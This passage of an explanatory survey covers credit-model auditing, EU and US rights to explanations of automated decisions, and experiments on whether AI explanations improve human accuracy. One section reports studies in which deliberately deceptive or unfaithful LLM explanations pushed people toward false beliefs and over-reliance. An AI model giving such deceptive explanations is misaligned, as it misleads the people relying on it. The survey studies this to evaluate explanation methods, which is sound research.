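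*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box tests and treats them as the minimum for any informative audit. These tests measure the system's actual behaviour, whatever kind of model it contains. The auditing games with language models give this view some support, since the most successful tool used only the text that the model produced. But the two positions are compatible. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than these tests, and the training data may well show her why a bank's model favours one group.

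Companies have resisted giving auditors deeper access to their models. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or by having them work in a secure room under legal obligations.

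### Testing outcomes independently

An auditor who wants to know whether a bank treats groups differently can also ignore the model and count its decisions. Suppose that the bank accepts 60% of 400 men and 45% of 400 women. The standard error of the 15-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely cause. Eight hundred decisions are enough to establish this gap, whereas checking narrow explanations could take billions.

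The bank can still distort the result if it chooses which records to hand over, so the auditor needs all of them or a sample she draws herself. She also won't learn from the counts why the gap exists or whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Until this year, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as banks, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The permission applies only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary.

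### What Europeans can demand

Most refused applicants can't audit the system that assessed them, but they may have a right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on her case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

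CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a credit scoring company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, but doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If the company claims that the description would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides. Someone independent may therefore see more than the customer does.

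SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) also quotes the Court's suggestion that the company could tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. It could expose direct discrimination if the company reported that a different sex or nationality would have changed the outcome. But the suggestion covers only the personal data that the company took into account. A company that leaves out ethnicity and uses postcode can explain the effect of postcode alone, and the customer doesn't learn how other people were treated.

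The judgment interprets the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which this right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a broader right. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a person review the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation must contain, because the two laws use similar language. If so, the explanation will probably also concern one borrower's case and not the lender's treatment of groups.

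Current explanation methods seem unlikely to satisfy these rights. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars examined explanations that such methods produced for a credit decision. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand, lacking in information and poorly suited to exercising legal rights. They also raised the problem that the company and the customer may want different things from an explanation.

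Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to request an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and for the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

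It is not entirely clear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, says that the parts of the Act that lawmakers did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 appears to be one of them. But lawmakers did postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which SmarterArticles notes include systems that evaluate creditworthiness. As of December 2026, the right therefore seems to be formally in force, but the classification it depends on is not, so a lender could dispute a borrower's request.

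Even when Article 86 applies fully, its wording entitles a person to the main elements of the decision about her. If the lender names ethnicity as one of them, she has evidence of discrimination. But the article doesn't entitle her to the acceptance rates that would reveal a parity gap.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision and to describe accurately the factors they actually considered. This comes close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful, whether a person or a model made the decision.

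But enforcement has weakened. In the Federal Register (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two pieces of guidance on these notices, including one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. It also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statute requires. The duty itself remains. The rule changes of April 2026 left the section on notices untouched, according to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

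An accurate notice can still hide a disparity. In the segregated city, the bank refuses 80 minority applicants and 20 majority applicants, and can truthfully give all 100 their postcode as the reason. Collecting every notice wouldn't reveal the acceptance rates, because accepted applicants don't receive one.

The same rule changes made such a disparity less useful as evidence. Under Regulation B's former "effects test", a neutral practice that hit one group harder could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the new rule eliminated this test from 21 July 2026. Using a neutral criterion such as postcode now counts as discrimination under Regulation B only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage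 a group. A notice that gives postcode as the reason doesn't show why the lender used it.

According to NCLC, applicants can still challenge unequal effects in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act, and in other lending under some state laws. One lawsuit against the new rule is pending in Washington, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second in Massachusetts on 29 October. NCLC represents plaintiffs in the second case, so it is not neutral, but its account of the rule change agrees with Cooley's.

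The Federal Reserve has also warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for examining their use of AI. The advocacy group Better Markets argues that the framework does not address the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

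From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require more than the federal notices do. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could then discover that her file wrongly lists a missed payment, but she would still see only her own file.

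## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate?

Doctors reading X-rays or loan officers assessing applications may see a model's recommendation and then make the decision themselves. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing leads them to accept more right advice, but also more wrong advice (over-reliance). Whether their decisions become more accurate then depends on how often the model is right.

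### When a person improves on the model

On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong answer. Suppose the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person accepts a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is then

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

and she beats the model only if

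$$(1-a)(1-w) > a\,(1-r)$$

The left side is the share of cases in which she overrides wrong advice, and the right side is the share in which she overrides correct advice, so she has to fix more mistakes than she introduces.

For example, suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes her accept more advice of both kinds.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
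| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 76 | 78 |

The explanation raises her accuracy from 76% to 78%, so an experiment that compared these two conditions would seem to show that it helped. But she would have reached 80% by accepting all of the model's answers. With the explanation, she catches only two of the model's 20 mistakes, down from eight, which makes her worse at her job if a hospital employs her to catch them.

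With a less accurate model, the same explanation makes her decisions less accurate. If the model is right in 60 of 100 cases and the acceptance rates stay the same, she makes 67 right decisions without explanations and 61 with them. When the model's accuracy is *a*, the explanation adds 0.10*a* to her accuracy and subtracts 0.30(1 − *a*), so it helps only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. An experimenter can therefore make this explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing how accurate the model is.

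More accurate models are also harder to improve on. To beat a model that is right 80% of the time, a person must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. The person in the example was 2.7 times as likely without explanations (40% against 15%) and only twice as likely with them (10% against 5%).

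### Gains that come from the recommendation

Many experiments have compared people who saw a model's recommendation and an explanation with people who worked alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies in which explanations had appeared to improve decisions. In all eight, the model alone would have done better than the person and the model together. The table gives the accuracy in four of them.

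| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In the first study, people with help did 23.5 points better than people alone. They could have gained 35.9 points by accepting every recommendation, even while ignoring the explanations.

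Studies can measure how much an explanation adds to accuracy by also testing people with the AI's prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The heat map therefore added 0.8 points, which was not a significant difference. Without the prediction-only condition, the heat map would have appeared to add 6 points.

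Leaving out the model's mistakes also makes explanations look more helpful than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct, to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance. When all the advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it raises their accuracy. If the example above included only correct advice, the explanation would seem to raise accuracy from 85% to 95%, and its effect on wrong advice would remain hidden.

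In other studies, people report whether they trust or understand the model. The review of medical imaging includes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heat maps high ratings for trust and clarity, and an experiment in which 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two kinds of attribution. Neither result shows that the explanations would improve anyone's decisions. People who trust a model more may well accept more of its wrong recommendations. In the bar exam experiment, irrelevant details raised both trust and over-reliance.

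### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.5 on this scale means 5 percentage points.

Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. People given an AI recommendation and an explanation did better than people without support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given only the recommendation by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation were 10 points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit clearly comes from the recommendation, although subtracting one figure from the other would be inexact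 because they come from partly different studies.

Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. The gain over AI-only support was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is just short of statistically significant.

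Haag found moderate variation between results, but most of it came from five unusual ones. Without them, the gain was 0.10 and the remaining results were fairly consistent, so the near-zero average probably doesn't hide large benefits in some studies and large harms in others. The gain also didn't differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. However, Haag's analysis covers only accuracy during the task, so explanations could still have other benefits, such as faster decisions or lasting learning.

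*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and smaller study, found the same contrast. Explainable AI improved people's performance overall, but the study found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes (standardised comparisons) from 106 experiments in 74 papers to test for complementary performance, which means that people and AI do better together than either would alone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. A supplement to the preprint version, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives separate results for systems with and without explanations.

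| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |

Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. This agrees with Haag's result but is weaker evidence, because many of the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks and participants. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on other matters, such as how people and AI divide the work. That may be premature, because *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, links explanations to better results where participants learned whether their answers were right.

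It mattered much more whether people or the model were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the model was better, as in 249 of the 370 comparisons, the combination fell short of the model by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used equally accurate models for two tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time, the model again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. In terms of the arithmetic above, they override the model more selectively.

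Comparisons with people alone may also be affected by publication bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, in these comparisons, smaller studies tended to report larger gains, as one would expect if researchers had left disappointing small studies unpublished. They found no signs of this bias in comparisons with whichever did better alone, the person or the model.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison. Studies in which the AI gave explanations reported larger gains over people alone, but those studies may also have differed in other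 ways, so *AutoAnalysis* treats this link as a hypothesis to test. It reports no similar link for the second comparison.

### A model as accurate as its users

When a model is much more accurate than its users, they have little chance of improving on it, however good the explanations are. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which the model and its users would be about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

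Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, for example 62.7%. The rest also saw one of several kinds of explanation:

- reasons for the recommended answer only;
- reasons for the model's two most likely answers;
- reasons for the recommended answer, with reasons for the runner-up added when the model's confidence was low.

For reviews, the reasons were highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For logic questions, they were short written arguments based on a test preparation book. About 100 people took part in each condition, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each right answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn the bonus by always copying the model, which was right 84% of the time.

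People working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone in every condition on all three tasks. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone and the model was right 84% of the time, but participants who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was 88% when they also saw reasons for the recommended answer, and no kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate on any task than the recommendation and confidence alone. Reasons chosen by a researcher did not lead to significantly higher accuracy than those from LIME.

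The totals combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the worked example. On book reviews, such reasons improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes in that task themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

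When the model's confidence was low, also showing people the reasons for its second choice made them less likely to agree with its recommendation. But their decisions weren't significantly more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the model still has to work out the right answer.

In each set of reviews, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores. Participants who saw the scores therefore had a good idea of where to be careful, which left less for an explanation to add. The study can't show whether explanations would have helped people who saw a recommendation without the confidence score. But most models can produce such a score, so a designer who is considering explanations should compare them with this simpler alternative.

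### Heat maps in a factory and a clinic

Professionals have benefited from explanations in some real tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, in which 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards. Of these boards, 28 had defects such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI model's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that marked the suspected defect.

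Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of sound boards that they approved. It was 88.6% for workers who saw only the model's score and 96.3% for those who saw the heat map, compared with 95.6% for the model by itself. Workers with heat maps found 93% of the defects, against 82% for workers who saw only the score, and spent no longer on each picture.

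In 2024, the researchers repeated the experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed a lesion. The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with a heat map. The model's balanced accuracy was 82.2%.

The published rates imply that the model made five mistakes in each experiment, so it was right on 195 of the 200 boards and 45 of the 50 X-rays. The table shows figures calculated from these counts: how many correct and incorrect recommendations an average participant overrode, and what share of their decisions were right when every picture counts equally.

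| Participants | Support | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score only | 12.7 of 195 | 4.3 of 5 | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| Factory workers | Score and heat map | 2.7 of 195 | 4.8 of 5 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Radiologists | Score only | 12.4 of 45 | 2.9 of 5 | 71% | 90% |
| Radiologists | Score and heat map | 8.1 of 45 | 2.5 of 5 | 79% | 90% |

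The factory workers with heat maps were more accurate than the model, correcting more mistakes than they introduced. Most of their advantage over the other workers came from overriding ten fewer correct recommendations. They also caught slightly more of the model's mistakes, but the model made only five, so this is weak evidence that heat maps help people notice errors in general.

The radiologists with heat maps accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, as in the worked example. They overrode 50.8% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 57.7% for radiologists who saw only the score. They were still more accurate overall because the model was right on 90% of the X-rays.

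The radiologists with heat maps did slightly better than the model on balanced accuracy, which gives each X-ray with a lesion about six times the weight of one without, but 11 points worse when every X-ray counts equally. They found about 1.3 more lesions than the model but raised about seven more false alarms. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms, since a missed lesion is usually more serious than an unnecessary scan. But the heat maps were not the reason the radiologists found more lesions than the model, because both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of them.

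Neither experiment included people working without AI, so they can't fully establish complementary performance. But they do provide good evidence that heat maps worked better than a numerical score in these two tasks. Unlike the score, the heat map showed participants where to look, and a factory worker could compare that place with the picture of a faultless board.

Senoner and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study, in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points over AI support without explanations. Participants in that study also saw explanations from a systematically biased model, which Senoner and colleagues think may have reduced their trust. If so, heat maps may help less in workplaces where the model sometimes makes serious errors than they did in the factory.

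### A model that is right half the time

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of much less reliable recommendations. In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All received AI recommendations, and 102 also saw SHAP values for features of the car. The original model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

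The researchers counted how often the AI's advice led someone to change a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. On average, each participant made 0.6 changes for the better and 1.0 for the worse. The advice therefore left participants with about 0.4 fewer right answers out of 12.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can both reduce and increase over-reliance. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, greater perceived transparency was directly associated with changing decisions for the worse less often. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with changing decisions for the worse more often. This indirect association was larger than the direct one.

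The experiment provides much weaker evidence about explanations themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent each person found the AI. Someone who tends to trust computers might rate the AI as transparent and competent and also follow its advice, whatever the screen shows. Seeing explanations correlated at only 0.04 with changes for the better and 0.11 with changes for the worse. With 200 participants, chance could easily produce either correlation.

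The ratings show why trust is a poor substitute for accuracy. Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent (correlation 0.77), even though its recommendations were no more reliable than a coin toss.

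## Do explanations written by language models help people judge their answers?

A heat map shows which parts of the input a model relied on, while a language model can write a paragraph arguing for its answer. The paragraph will usually be fluent whether the answer is right or wrong, and the model can argue just as fluently for a different answer if asked. The explanation may also be unfaithful, because it can leave out what actually produced the answer.

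Written explanations help people judge a model's answers only if the explanations of wrong answers are visibly worse. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that 90% of both right and wrong answers come with a convincing argument. A reader who finds an argument convincing should still give the answer a 50% chance of being right. If only 60% of the wrong answers come with a convincing argument, the chance rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

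### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

People who read a language model's ordinary explanations can barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read models' answers and estimate the probability that each was right. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o normally give. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, where guessing would give 0.5. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. On multiple-choice questions, readers' errors were mostly overestimates of how likely the model was to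 be right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Readers were most confident when the explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident when they were short, and least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, so the extra text didn't help readers judge the answers.

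Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

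An explanation can also do harm by supporting a false answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half saw only the labels, and the others also saw explanations by GPT-3, a much older model. Many labels were deliberately wrong, with explanations written to support them.

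Adding an explanation to a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations of wrong labels also changed people's ratings more than explanations of right labels did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may account for this. A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move closer to it.

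The false explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reason could be true without the label being right. For example, hiring a politician's former campaign manager does not show that a news channel plans to expand. The study's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), estimates that invalid explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points but made no significant difference for true headlines. Readers could apparently notice that a conclusion didn't follow, which doesn't require knowing whether the reason is true.

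Checking the facts is harder, even for researchers. The preprint also covers trivia, and one of its examples labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true. It therefore labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The published results come from headlines, so this error does not affect them.

### Three degrees of persuasion

Danry and colleagues chose the falsehoods and had the model generate explanations supporting them. In ordinary use, a model explains its own predictions, and its developer can choose how persuasive the explanations should be. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether how persuasive an explanation is affects people's decisions. Half of their 320 participants judged whether people described in census records earned more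 than a certain income, and the other half judged whether secondary school students would pass a class. GPT-4o's predictions for these tasks were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

In each task, 40 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The extremely persuasive version used exaggerated and manipulative language. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage skimming. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

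Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance (the share of predictions that participants followed) and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support (p = 0.44). Reliance differed significantly (p = 0.03), but only neutral explanations raised it significantly compared with AI-only support. Reliance was lower with the extreme version than with the neutral one, perhaps because participants found the extreme arguments unconvincing.

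In an exploratory analysis, the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones. Participants in every group followed right predictions more often, so they could partly tell the two apart. But explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The study therefore can't rule out a small effect on accuracy in either direction.

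About 30% of participants with AI-only support and 31% of those with neutral explanations were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive versions, but these differences were not significant. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared.

### Arguments for and against

A model that can generate arguments for any answer can also generate arguments against its own answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, whom they expected to understand the explanations but not to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether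 each of eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 was correct. Four were, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote all the arguments.

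Palod and colleagues report the precision *P*, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and the recall *R*, which is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures also determine *W*, the share of wrong answers accepted:

$$P = \frac{R}{R+W} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

For participants who saw the answer alone, this gives 60.9 × 46.7/53.3, or about 53%. The table shows the results for all five groups.

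| Support | Precision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives the share of wrong answers accepted directly, and its figures agree with the derived ones to within 1.5 points.

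In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2, and led to as many correct judgments as two-sided explanations did. These results don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right from wrong. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and every kind of explanation produced less of it than the answer alone. They draw the same conclusion about one-sided arguments as about reasoning traces, and there the results fit better, since acceptance of wrong answers was highest with one-sided arguments. But even these arguments raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

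The two-sided explanations stand out for reducing acceptance of wrong answers. Participants who saw them accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same as participants who saw only the answer, so the explanations did not simply make people warier. That was a reasonable worry because in an earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people were less confident with two-sided explanations than with retrieved passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

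But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The drop from 53% to 47% could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 58% and 47%. The rise from 61% to 76% in acceptance of right answers is more than twice its standard error. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats each person's judgments as independent. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons.

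The content of the two-sided explanations is another reason for caution. In the paper's example, the model correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer lists possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but doesn't identify any in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral still can't tell whether the model made one of these mistakes. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 57% of the answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. On problems that they said they knew how to solve, they judged 62% correctly with two-sided explanations and 80% with the answer alone. These subgroups are even smaller, but doubts that help one reader might mislead another who already knows how to solve the problem.

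Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Yet DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments after R1 had produced the answers, so the arguments could not be a record of how R1 reached those answers.

### A clear gain on law school admission questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit in one experiment. The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with a short argument and four possible answers. They chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four, and they paid students for each right answer.

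Groups of 20 students saw the model's answer alone or with the model's explanation, an explanation based on the test preparation book that Bansal and colleagues had used, or the probability that the model assigned to each option.

| Support | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
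| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were the only group to do better than the model, which was right on 60% of the questions. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did not merely make all advice more persuasive. To correct an answer, a student had to pick the right option from the remaining three, which is harder than rejecting the model's choice.

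About two thirds of the 24-point gain over AI-only support came from students accepting more right answers (0.6 × 26.7 = 16 points), and the rest came from correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20 = 8 points). Students could have made part of this gain without any explanation. Those who saw only the answer rejected more than a third of the model's right answers, and would have raised their score to 60% by accepting every answer.

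The gain in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence on correcting mistakes comes from only four questions. If an explanation revealed the right answer to one of them, that could raise the correction rate by up to 25 points, more than the whole 20-point improvement. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correction, so one of the two is probably a copying error. As in the factory and X-ray experiments, no group worked without AI, so complementary performance remains uncertain.

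The same explanations might not help on other tasks. In Cohen and colleagues' other task, 100 students solved visual puzzles in which a pattern of eight panels determines the missing ninth, with eight options to choose from. The models were again right on six puzzles out of ten. Students were right 24.6% of the time without AI and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with it. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference to their accuracy.

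Probabilities produced the highest accuracy and helped students correct 37.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for written explanations. The differences in correction were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The comparison is also imperfect because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations while a specialised network supplied the probabilities, and each model had its own selection of puzzles.

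The researchers also calculated how many answers would have been right if a computer had used the network's answer whenever its highest probability was more than 10 points above the second highest, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles. The calculation used answers from students who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs a separate test.

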